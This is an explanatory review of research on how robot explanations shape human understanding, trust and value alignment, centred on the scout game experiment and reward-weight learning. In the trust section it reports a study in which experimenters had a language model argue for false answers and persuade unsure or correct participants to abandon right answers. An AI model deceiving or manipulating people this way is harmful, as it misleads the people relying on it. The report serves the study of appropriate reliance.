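# How the form of a robot's explanation affects human trust and value alignment

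## Kinds of explanation and what the experiments measure

A robot working with a person often proposes a plan, and the person decides whether to let it go ahead. An explanation is whatever the robot adds to the proposal, such as its reasons, the results it predicts or the steps to come. The form of an explanation includes both this content and its length, medium and timing. Researchers compare forms by giving different groups of people different explanations of the same behaviour. They then measure what each group understood, how much it trusted the robot, and how well the robot learned what the people wanted.

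In a hypothetical case, a household robot has to carry a glass of water from the kitchen to the study. It can cross the living room, where an open laptop lies on a low table, or use the hallway, which takes 20 seconds longer. It proposes the hallway, and it could explain that plan in at least seven ways.

| Content | Message to the person |
|---|---|
| Reason | "Keeping water away from your laptop has priority over speed." |
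| Predicted benefit | "On this route the water stays two metres from your laptop." |
| Benefit with its cost | "On this route the water stays two metres from your laptop, but it arrives 20 seconds later." |
| Confidence level | "I am 90% confident that I can deliver the water without a spill." |
| Sensor reading | "My camera detects an open laptop on the living-room table." |
| List of steps | "I will leave the kitchen, follow the hallway and enter the study." |
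| Contrast with another plan | "I could save 20 seconds by crossing the living room, but I would pass within half a metre of your laptop. The time is not worth the risk." |

All seven messages can be true of the same plan, but a listener can infer different things from each. A reason explanation gives the goal or priority behind an action. An outcome explanation gives the result the robot expects, which is weaker evidence of its priorities than it seems. Someone who hears only that the water will stay two metres from the laptop can't tell whether the robot chose the hallway for that reason or to avoid a rug. If the message adds that the route takes 20 seconds longer, the listener at least knows that the robot put something ahead of saving that time. A confidence level doesn't reveal the robot's goals, since a robot can be 90% sure that its plan will succeed and still be pursuing the wrong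 goal.

The sensor reading gives a fact and leaves the listener to guess why it matters. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews work that separates what a robot is going to do from how and why it will do it. The list of steps covers only the how, which some researchers call a mechanistic explanation. They call an explanation that gives the purpose functional.

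A contrastive explanation, like the one in the last row, answers the question "why this instead of that?" The action taken is the *fact* and the alternative is the *foil*. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows that specifying a foil can shorten the answer. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that picks actions from stored plans based on its goals and its information about the situation. In Winikoff's example, the agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. It answers a plain "why?" with six items: the goal of getting kitchen coffee, two facts about the cards, the absence of a colleague whose office also has coffee, a preference for its own card over someone else's, and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. It answers "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" with only two items, that it had the card and that it ranked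 that option higher.

The foil can also filter out useful information. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot explained why it had used a spatula instead of tossing a pancake. That choice of foil removed the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. People preferred the full explanation in this scenario, perhaps because few of them had expected a robot to toss pancakes.

### Values as weights

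Researchers describe a robot's priorities precisely by writing them as numerical weights. Each measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour is called a feature, and its weight sets how much it counts. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, study a delivery robot that picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, use four weights that add up to 1 in their scout game, where a person directs three robot scouts across an unknown map.

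Suppose the household robot scores its two routes from 0 to 1 on speed and on laptop safety. The living room gets 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for safety, and the hallway gets 0.4 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety, the totals are:

- living room: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48
- hallway: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75

The robot takes the hallway. If the weights are swapped, the living room scores higher, 0.72 to 0.55. The routes tie when the weight on speed is about 0.545.

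In this setting, value alignment means agreement between the weights the robot acts on and the weights the person wants it to act on. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, surveyed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse and often shallow. The term can mean matching objective functions, but it can also refer to social norms or broad ethical aims. The robot experiments mostly use the first, narrower sense because it can be measured.

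A robot usually starts without the right reward weights. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes the standard problem, in which a person and a robot work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the reward weights from the person's behaviour. The Bayesian version in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) keeps a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and updates these probabilities after every observed choice.

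Suppose the household robot starts by treating its owner as equally likely to be safety-first or speed-first. In its model, a safety-first owner would pick the hallway 90% of the time and a speed-first owner 20% of the time. If the owner picks the hallway, the probability of "safety-first" rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. A second hallway choice raises it to about 0.95.

A single choice doesn't reveal the robot's exact speed weight, though. Every weight below 0.545 leads to the hallway, so robots with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 behave identically on this errand. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) likewise points out that an optimal action in one test situation doesn't establish that the values match. An explanation could help by exposing a wrong weight before the robot meets a situation in which that weight does damage.

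### Four outcomes that can come apart

An explanation can affect how well a person understands the robot, how much they trust it, how willing they are to correct it, and how accurately the robot estimates their values. A person may understand the robot without trusting it, trust it without correcting it well, or correct it well without the robot learning their values.

An owner who thinks the laptop is junk may trust the robot less after learning that it puts the laptop first, even though the owner now understands it better. Hearing "90% confident" may increase the owner's trust without revealing anything new about the robot's goals. Someone who sees that the robot is too cautious may not bother to object over a difference of 20 seconds. Corrections can also make the robot's estimates worse. If the owner rejects the hallway because a child is asleep beside it, and the robot has no feature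 for noise, it will wrongly raise its estimate of the speed weight.

An explanation can improve people's understanding without increasing their trust or reliance, and can even make them worse at correcting errors. In the scout game, fuller explanations improved people's estimates of the robots' values, compared with brief ones, but not the robots' estimates of people's values or people's trust. The clearest example comes from outside robotics. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people priced New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and its formula was either shown or hidden. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its formula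 hidden. When the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the price less than people who could not.

### How experimenters measure them

The most direct test of understanding is to ask people what the system will do next and compare their guess with what it does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the price people guessed a model would predict and the price it predicted. Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of how well people understand a robot's reward function. People describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the best behaviour.

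Sukkerd and colleagues used a test closer to everyday need. They gave people a set of priorities in dollars (a second of travel time might cost $1), showed them the robot's route and asked whether it was the best available for those priorities. About half of the 99 people in the analysis also saw contrastive explanations with gains and losses, and their odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher. The question was harder when the robot's priorities differed from the person's. Under the fitted model, a typical participant in such a case had about a 44% chance of answering correctly without an explanation, which is worse than guessing, and about a 75% chance with one. People were no less confident in these cases, although they were more likely to be wrong.

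*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman, 2020) uses a definition from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers try to measure this attitude with questionnaires, but not all of them cover the same thing. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two. One includes the item "What percent of the time was the robot reliable", which calls for a judgement of performance, and the other includes "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy", which is about a feeling.

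Compliance, the share of a person's decisions that match the robot's recommendation, measures behaviour instead. Its weakness is that people sometimes agree with a recommendation because they had already reached the same answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore also used the *weight of advice*, which compares an estimate made before seeing the advice with one made after:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

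Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees $1.4 million from the model and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

People's ratings can differ from their behaviour, which is why Sanneman recommends collecting both. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but followed the two equally. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. People also follow advice they have good reason to doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed factual questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. After four rounds in which the screen had shown them that the model was wrong, people who were unsure of their own answer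 still switched to the model's on 61% of final questions.

Experiments measure willingness to correct by how often people reject a proposal, or by how far they move away from a plainly bad recommendation. Neither measure distinguishes people who are unwilling to correct an error from those who don't notice it. In the apartment study, participants seem to have missed the errors. When the experimenters added text that flagged the unusual apartments, the gap between clear and black-box models essentially disappeared.

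For the robot's estimate of the person's values, and for the person's estimate of the robot's, researchers compare rankings. Kendall's tau does this pair by pair. Suppose the owner ranks four goals as laptop safety, speed, quiet, battery life, and the robot's estimate ranks them as laptop safety, quiet, speed, battery life. Four goals make six pairs. The rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one, speed against quiet, so

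tau = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 on average for unrelated rankings. With four goals and no ties, a group average of 0.5 means an average of 1.5 pairs of goals in the wrong order per person. Tau ignores the size of the weights, so it can miss differences that change what the robot does. For example, speed weights of 0.52 and 0.9 both put speed ahead of safety, so tau is 1, but the robot with 0.52 takes the hallway and the robot with 0.9 crosses the living room.

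### Why higher trust is not a success in itself

The household robot might make 100 proposals, of which 80 are right. With one explanation, people accept all 80 right proposals and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. With another, they accept 76 right proposals and 4 wrong ones. The first group complies more often (95 times against 80), but the second makes more correct decisions (92 against 85). False trust, the share of accepted proposals that are wrong, is 16% in the first group and 5% in the second.

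Calibrated trust is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe its behavioural counterpart, appropriate reliance, as telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Their review covers 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Interventions, including explanations, had mixed effects, improving it in seven studies, harming it in five and having no explicit effect in six.

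People also seem to need information from outside the conversation to calibrate their trust. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model always ended by arguing for a falsehood against people who were confident and correct. Among people who had seen the right answers along the way, 21% gave in to a model that had been wrong throughout, and 67% gave in to one that had been right until then. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, which is not a reliable difference. When people could see that the model had a good record, most trusted it enough to give up a correct answer.

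### What a comparison between groups can show

In a between-participants design, each person sees only one version of the explanation, which researchers should assign at random. In Winikoff's data, people's general trust in technology correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and in a search-and-rescue drone (0.38). So if people could choose whether to read explanations, technology enthusiasts might choose them more often, and their existing trust would then look like an effect of the explanations. Random assignment balances enthusiasts and sceptics across the groups on average, although small groups can still be uneven by chance.

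The system's behaviour also has to stay fixed. Every participant in the apartment study saw the same predicted prices, so any difference between groups had to come from the presentation. This is harder to arrange with a robot that learns. Yuan and colleagues gave every group robot scouts with the same decision rules, but if an explanation changes a person's answers, it changes what the scouts learn and therefore what they propose next. A difference between groups is then still an effect of the explanation, but it can include the effects of these changed proposals.

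Random assignment alone does not show which part of a message caused its effect. Winikoff divided 104 people among full, contrastive and no explanations, and trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both robots. The contrastive explanations were also shorter, so either the contrast or the brevity may explain the difference. Neither kind of explanation differed reliably from giving none, so it could also be that long explanations reduce trust and short ones leave it unchanged. Separating these possibilities would require short and long versions of each kind of explanation. The apartment study had a crossed design of this kind and found that people did worst with the model that was both transparent and complex, which a two-group comparison would have missed.

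Results can also depend on when people see the model and when trust is measured. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for people's own estimates before introducing the model, people who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, though this comparison across experiments is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Robots Say No* that explaining a refusal didn't soften the first drop in trust but helped trust recover later, so a single questionnaire straight after the refusal would have missed the benefit.

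## How robots in the scout game infer a person's values from yes and no

Yuan and colleagues built the Scout Exploration Game for their experiment. In the game, one person commands three robot scouts on a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts start in the bottom right corner and have to find a safe path to the top left. They learn what a tile holds only when they come close to it. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting resources (gold bricks).

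The goals conflict, since a detour for gold takes time. Before the game starts, the commander receives four percentages, adding up to 100, that fix how much each goal counts. Of the seven possible sets, four have one dominant goal, two split the importance between two goals, and one gives weight to every goal except resources. The scouts never see these percentages and begin with a weight of 0.25 on each goal. The commander can only accept or reject the plans that the scouts propose.

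### One round of the game

Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, a dissertation by one of the game's designers, sets out the loop that the program runs. With the commander's part filled in, a round goes like this:

1. The scouts observe the tiles around them and update their shared map.
2. They compute a joint plan from their current weights, and each scout proposes its own path. In two of the three experimental groups, an explanation comes with the proposal.
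3. The commander accepts or rejects each path, then rates how satisfying the proposals and explanations were.
4. The scouts update their weights from the three answers.
5. A scout with an accepted path follows it as far as the terrain allows. A scout with a rejected path makes a new plan from the updated weights and carries it out without asking again.

The last rule keeps the scouts autonomous. If they could keep proposing until the commander said yes, the commander would in effect be controlling them remotely. The rule also limits the feedback the scouts get, since the commander has only eight possible replies per round (yes or no to each of three scouts) and a game lasts about 16 rounds.

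To score a joint plan, the scouts simulate it on a sample of maps that fit what they have seen so far. They average across these maps how far the plan advances each of the four goals by the end of the game. These four averages are the plan's features, and its value is their weighted sum, as with the household robot's two routes.

### Taking an answer literally

The scouts' first way of learning takes each answer as a verdict on the path. For each proposed path, they compare the joint plans that include it with the joint plans that don't. The result is a feature difference, with one number per goal. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives the weighted gain from including the path. The model of the commander is then

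P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β1 × weighted gain))

The commander has a 50% chance of accepting a path with no gain, and the chance rises with the gain. The constant β1 sets how closely the commander's answers follow the gain. At β1 = 0, the chance is 50% whatever the gain.

After the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), the scouts move their weights a small step in the direction that makes this answer more probable:

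change in weights = learning rate × β1 × (answer − P(accept)) × feature difference

For three proposals, the robots add up three such changes, then adjust the result if necessary so that the weights stay positive and sum to 1.

Suppose a scout proposes a fast path that neglects the other goals, with a feature difference of (0.6, −0.2, −0.3, −0.1) for time, devices, exploration and resources. At equal weights of 0.25, the weighted gain is 0, so P(accept) is 0.5. With β1 = 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, a yes adds 0.1 times the feature difference to the weights (0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1), making them (0.31, 0.23, 0.22, 0.24). If P(accept) had been 0.9, a yes would have changed the weights only a fifth as much.

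### Taking an answer as a lesson

Someone who knows that the scouts are learning may answer to teach them. A commander who cares mostly about exploration might reject an acceptable fast path because a yes would mislead the scouts about the commander's values. The scouts' second learning method is designed to use this deliberate teaching.

The robots' inference method adapts an algorithm from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). In that work, a teacher picks the example from a batch that would bring a naive learner closest to the truth. The learner is less naive than the teacher assumes, because it looks for parameters that would explain both the example and the teacher's choice of it over the rest of the batch. The paper proves that this speeds up learning under mild assumptions, and it reports an advantage with human teachers as well.

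In the scout game, the teacher chooses among the eight possible replies. The scouts model the commander as someone who knows their current weights and can foresee what the literal rule would do with each reply:

q(reply) ∝ exp(−β2 × squared distance between the weights after that reply and the true weights)

Replies that would bring the scouts closer to the truth are more probable, and β2 sets how strongly. The scouts then look for weights that make the reply probable both as a verdict and as a lesson. Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, derives the update by multiplying the two probabilities, taking the logarithm and differentiating. The result is the literal step plus an extra term:

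extra change = 2 × β2 × (learning rate)² × (g(reply) − average g)

Here g(reply) is the literal change before multiplying by the learning rate. The average is over all the replies a teacher might have sent, weighted by q. The learning rate is squared because it scales both the change the teacher foresees and the step the scouts take.

Since q depends on the true weights, which the scouts are trying to infer, they substitute the weights that the literal rule has just produced. In the worked case with β2 = 1, a yes is then at distance zero from the substituted weights and a no is at a squared distance of 0.02. A teacher would therefore say yes with a probability of about 0.505, and the extra term is about 0.04 times the feature difference.

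| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After a yes, literal rule | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| After a yes, with the extra term | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| After a no, literal rule | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| After a no, with the extra term | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

In this case, the teaching assumption makes the answer count for about 40% more. With a single proposal, the extra term always points in the same direction as the literal step. Unlike the literal step, it doesn't shrink when the scouts expected the answer. But because the shortcut treats the weights the scouts have just computed as the truth, it counts any reply as the best lesson available, and a careless yes gets the same 40% increase as a considered one.

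### Why the scouts propose their best plan

A robot designed to learn as fast as possible would choose its proposals differently. In active learning, a program picks its own questions, usually those with the highest expected information gain. For yes-or-no questions, these tend to be the ones whose answers are hard to predict. An answer carries one bit of information if the scouts put the probability of a yes at 50%, but less than half a bit on average if they put it at 90%.

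Yuan and colleagues decided against having the scouts propose plans they are very unsure about, because such plans can make the scouts look unreliable and give the commander a false picture of their priorities. Someone who sees a scout head for a distant gold brick will probably conclude that it values gold, when it was only testing whether the commander does. The scouts therefore propose the plan that scores highest under their current weights. If suspicious devices matter a great deal and all three paths ignore them, the commander can see the error and reject the paths.

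The proposals are themselves a weak kind of explanation, since many different weights can lead to the same three paths. The argument for best-plan proposals is plausible, but the experiment had no group that received the most informative proposals, so we don't know how much faster the scouts would have learned from those or whether people would have trusted the scouts less.

### How ratings shape the wording

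The explanations come from templates. The planner supplies the content, which includes the state of the map and the scouts' current weights. A separate program chooses the sentence form and fills in the blanks. For example, one brief explanation describes a path as "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time".

Each template has attributes, such as whether it describes a counterfactual or names a target. After every round, the program uses the commander's satisfaction rating to update its estimate of which attributes the commander currently likes, then uses that estimate to choose the next template. It makes the estimate with a hidden Markov model, which can track preferences that change during the game.

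One attribute marks shortened versions of messages that the commander has already seen. The designers call these "ritualized", after a process in animal communication. Many young chimpanzees raise an arm when they are about to hit a playmate, and over time the raised arm alone becomes an invitation to play. Similarly, a commander who has read the full message several times may need only a fragment of it.

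The ratings are a questionable guide to what helps the scouts learn. The question is meant to measure how much the explanations helped people understand the game and guide the scouts correctly. But commanders don't find out whether their guidance was correct, so a pleasant template can score as well as an informative one. Because of the ratings, two people in the same experimental group may also read differently worded explanations, so comparing groups means comparing families of messages.

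### How an explanation can reach the weights

Both updates use the scouts' current weights, the features of the proposed paths and the commander's answers, but not the text of the explanation. People also rated their trust in the scouts and guessed the scouts' weights during the game, but the scouts did not use those responses. Since the learning rule is the same in every group, an explanation can improve the scouts' estimate only by changing which buttons the commander presses.

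This could happen with the fast path from the worked case. Suppose exploration is the commander's top goal. They accept the path because it looks fine on the map, and under the literal rule the weight on exploration falls from 0.25 to 0.22. If an explanation had mentioned that the path saves time but reduces exploration, they might have rejected it, and the weight would have risen to 0.28. The next proposals would then differ too.

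Explanations could also make the scouts' model of the commander more accurate. The teaching assumption requires a commander who knows the scouts' current weights. A commander who sees only three paths has to guess those weights, while one who reads an account of the scouts' priorities comes closer to meeting the assumption. The scouts can't take full advantage of this because they don't adjust β1 or β2 to how well informed the commander is, so they treat an informed yes and a guess as equally reliable.

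The scouts learned more accurate values from the people who received explanations, so the explanations presumably improved some answers. More detail doesn't necessarily help further, because once the commander knows enough to choose the right one of eight replies, additional explanation can improve their understanding without changing what the scouts learn.

### Where the model of the commander could fail

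The scouts model a commander's values as a weighted sum, which treats every gold brick as equally valuable. A real commander may need one brick and have no use for a fourth. They would accept an early detour for gold and reject a later one. The scouts would raise the weight on resources and then lower it again, although the commander's wishes never changed. Yuan and colleagues point out that a nonlinear value function could replace the weighted sum without changing the rest of the method. Their experiment doesn't test how well this would work, because participants received their values as four percentages, which matched the scouts' model by design.

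The literal rule also assumes that the commander judges each path on its own. If two scouts propose to explore the same corner, a sensible commander might accept one and reject the other as redundant. The scouts would treat the rejection as evidence that the commander places less value on exploration.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to treat teaching as ordinary behaviour or to treat ordinary behaviour as teaching. In one example, a robot watches a person walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A robot that expects teaching concludes that it is probably forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. That conclusion is far too strong if the person just happened to take the pavement.

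They prove that, in any game where person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour. When people behave ordinarily, a robot that expects this does at least as well as one that expects teaching. It does at least as well as before if the person starts teaching in a way that suits it. A robot that expects teaching has an advantage only once the person is teaching.

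Even that advantage did not appear in Milli and Dragan's data, which came from 60 people who moved through small grids with safe and dangerous tiles. Some knew that a learner would see their moves. With this group, the robot that expected teaching still inferred the dangers slightly less accurately than the literal robot did, although the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, but estimating this for each person didn't help.

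This conflicts with the advantage that the teacher-aware algorithm showed with human teachers, and the tasks differ too much to say which result carries over to the scout game. One reason to side with Milli and Dragan is that a commander's yes is an order as well as a lesson, because the scout then follows the path. A commander who rejects a decent path to teach the scout something gives up that path, and many people may prefer to take it. In the experiment with people, no group's scouts used the literal rule alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra term helped or hurt.

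The scouts can represent the commander's values only as positive weights on a fixed list of four goals. If the commander rejects the fast path for a reason that isn't on the list, such as danger to the scout, the scouts misread the answer, just like the household robot that had no feature for noise. They also can't represent a commander who wants them to leave the gold where it is, because no weight can be negative. More answers don't solve this problem, and the scouts may consistently settle on the wrong weights.

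### Keeping a belief instead of one set of weights

The scouts store only a single set of average weights. This is enough to choose a plan, because the expected value of a weighted sum depends only on the average weights. But the averages don't record how certain the scouts are. At the start, the scouts have no information about what the commander wants, so they store 0.25 for each goal, and they would store the same numbers if they had firm evidence that all four goals mattered equally.

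A belief-based robot, like the household robot that weighed "safety-first" against "speed-first", keeps this information. Suppose it considers four possible commanders, each with a weight of 0.7 on a different goal and 0.1 on each of the others. If the commander accepts the fast path from the worked case, the robot's probability that time is the commander's top goal rises from 25% to about 29%. A robot already certain that the weights were equal would learn nothing from the same answer, but the scouts would make the same move in both situations.

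In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper, Li, Shi and colleagues simulate a person who has to infer the robot's belief from what the robot does. In earlier methods of this kind, the simulated person could read that belief directly. The new method keeps 100 guesses at the robot's belief, gives more weight to those that would have made the robot's latest action likely, and resamples. The simulated person then uses this estimate to choose actions that teach the robot something. The robot's own learning is simpler because it updates its belief as if the person already knew it, on the grounds that the person's estimate will eventually match the robot's actual belief.

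Li and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks, choosing ingredients for a dish and collecting rewards on a grid. It inferred the partner's preferences more accurately than three older algorithms. They also varied how consistently the simulated partner chose good actions. When the partner acted almost at random, its estimate of the robot's belief never settled. With three increasingly consistent partners, the estimate came to match the robot's belief after about 260, 140 and 80 steps. Yet the robot ended up less sure of the most consistent partner's true preferences than of the moderately consistent partner's. A person can therefore understand correctly what a robot believes even when that belief is inaccurate.

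No human took part in these tests, and even 80 steps would be a lot for a person, who gives about 16 rounds of answers in a scout game. The robot also gave no explanations, so its partner had to infer its belief from its actions alone. A robot that stated its current belief could spare a human partner much of that work.

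## The scout game experiment: no explanation, benefits only, or benefits and costs

Yuan and colleagues tested whether explanations help the scouts and their commander understand each other. They randomly assigned each student a set of percentages and one of three versions of the game, which differed only in the text that came with the proposals. Their analysis covers 135 students from two Californian universities, 45 for each version, who played in a web browser for course credit.

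| Group | Text that came with a proposed path |
|---|---|
| Proposal only | "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory" |
| Brief explanation | The same, plus one benefit: the path is "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time" |
| Full explanation | The brief text, plus a panel on gains, costs and the scouts' changing priorities: the scout wants to save time "at the cost of map exploration and resource collection" |

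Before playing, the students watched an introduction to their version of the game and took a quiz on the rules. Anyone who failed the quiz twice, or took more than 20 minutes to reach the game, could not take part. During the game, the assigned percentages stayed on the screen. Every second round, the students set four sliders to show how much they thought the scouts valued each goal at that moment. Every fifth round, they answered two questions about trust, one on how confident they were in the scouts and one on how harmful they expected the scouts' actions to be.

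As with the household robot, only the message that mentions a cost gives much evidence of the scouts' priorities. If the scouts sacrifice exploration and resources for speed, they probably rank time above both, which gives the likely order within two of the six pairs of goals.

### How well the scouts learned the assigned values

The scouts' weights for the four goals matched the order of the assigned percentages more closely with explanations. Kendall's tau between the weights and the percentages was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of goals in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2, or about 60%, 70% and 75%.

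| | Random ranking | Proposal only | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Pairs in the right order, out of six | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

These shares are approximate because some of the assigned goals tied. Suppose a student assigns 70 percent to time and 10 percent to each of the other three goals. Then only the three pairs that include time have a correct order. Under the common version of tau that adjusts for ties, scouts that rank time first and give the other goals three different weights score only 0.71, and scouts that rank time second score 0.24. For students like this one, an average tau of 0.2 would mean that the scouts typically ranked the top goal second. At 0.5, the top goal's average position would be about midway between first and second.

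The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds, and still differed at the end. The scouts in the proposal-only group also improved, but they had started with four equal weights, so they had no ranking at first. Yuan and colleagues write that the scouts in every group ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance correctly by the first quarter. If that figure refers to pairs, it corresponds to a tau of 0.2, and guessing would get 50% right.

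The experiment did not detect a difference between brief and full explanations on this measure, but that doesn't show that the two work equally well. With 45 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The full group also had the higher tau, so the extra text may have helped the scouts a little.

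### How well people understood the scouts

Without explanations, the students' estimates of the scouts' weights were no more accurate after about 15 rounds of seeing the scouts' proposals than at the beginning of the game. Both explanation groups improved. The full group was the most accurate from the halfway point on, while the brief group was reliably more accurate than the proposal-only group only at the end. Judging by the reported test statistics, the final gap in accuracy between full explanations and none was about 1.1 standard deviations, with the brief group roughly in the middle.

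The full group's lead over the brief group is less secure. The p-values were 0.019 at the halfway point, 0.030 at three quarters and 0.031 at the end, but they come from largely the same people, so they aren't independent confirmations. A strict correction for comparing three pairs of groups would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which none of the three meets. However, such a strict correction is less necessary because the groups as a whole differed clearly at each of these points.

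The students' accuracy levelled off halfway through the game with full explanations and three quarters of the way through with brief ones. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), a public summary from the Beijing institute where several of the researchers worked, gives only the halfway figure.

Full explanations saved rounds but almost no time. The games had about the same number of rounds, but they lasted 32.3 minutes on average with full explanations and 22.5 with brief ones. If the rounds took equally long throughout, the longer game was half over at about 16 minutes and the shorter one three quarters over at about 17. Both groups would then have needed about the same time to form a stable view of the scouts, although the full group's view was more accurate. Saving rounds is still useful when a robot makes a risky move in each one.

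The comparison between the explanation groups and the proposal-only group also has a problem. The correct answer to the slider question is whatever weights the scouts hold at that moment, and those weights were closer to the assigned percentages in the explanation groups. Students who assumed that the scouts had learned the assigned percentages, and copied them from the screen, would score about 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 in the brief group and 0.5 in the full group without knowing anything more about the scouts. This could explain some of the apparent gain in understanding. Researchers should be able to check with the public data, *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), by comparing the students' slider settings with both the scouts' weights and the assigned percentages.

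### Why better understanding did not lead to better teaching

Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why full explanations improved people's understanding without clearly improving the scouts' learning. The students may have had no attention to spare, since they had to deal with three messages and a changing map in every round. Or a limited understanding may be enough to pick the best of only eight replies.

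The playing times are weak evidence against the first reason. Students with full explanations spent about two minutes on each round, versus 1.4 minutes for those with brief ones, and learned more about the scouts. They evidently took in at least some of the text, though they may not have had enough attention left to use it in their answers.

The second reason is more plausible. A commander who rejects a path because its main benefit is speed would also reject it after reading that it misses some gold. A simpler map would test the first reason, because it would free up attention without changing the eight replies. Letting people rate each path from 1 to 10 would test the second. The experiment included neither variation.

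The scouts' learning already differed between the groups after a quarter of the game, but the reported differences in people's understanding of the scouts' current weights start only at the halfway point. This timing suggests an alternative to Yuan and colleagues' account, in which explanations help people understand the weights, so they give better answers and the scouts learn more. The students may have answered better early on because the text told them what each path would achieve, whatever they believed about the weights. The brief sentence already gives the main benefit, which would explain why the scouts learned about as much from both groups that read explanations. This evidence is thin, however, because the students had used the sliders only about twice by the end of the first quarter.

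Chance could also explain part of the split. Full explanations did better than brief ones on both measures, but the difference was significant on only one. To show that full explanations help people's understanding more than the scouts' learning, Yuan and colleagues would need to compare the two gains directly, and they don't report such a comparison.

### Trust did not follow alignment

Yuan and colleagues found no significant differences in trust among the three groups. They suggest that trust depends on a robot's social intelligence as well as its performance, and that one short game may not change how people see its social intelligence. They also point out that the scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake and always reached the far corner in the end, so people had reason to trust them with or without an explanation. The question about harmful outcomes is a weak test because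 there was little harm to expect in any version.

Although students trusted the scouts equally, they should have trusted the ones that gave no explanations less, because those scouts learned the assigned values much less well. The students who worked with them may not have noticed the problem, since they had learned nothing measurable about the scouts' weights and each student saw only one version, which left them no better scouts for comparison.

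This complicates proposals to let robots respond to people's trust. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should estimate a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction while it works, and should include satisfaction in its reward. For example, it might slow down to regain a user's trust when that trust is falling. In the scout game, trust ratings would have given the scouts little indication of whether they had learned the right values.

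People can more easily spot a robot that drives badly than one that drives well towards the wrong goal. In a pilot study, Tsoi and colleagues told students to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know which instruction the students had received rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instruction at 0.69.

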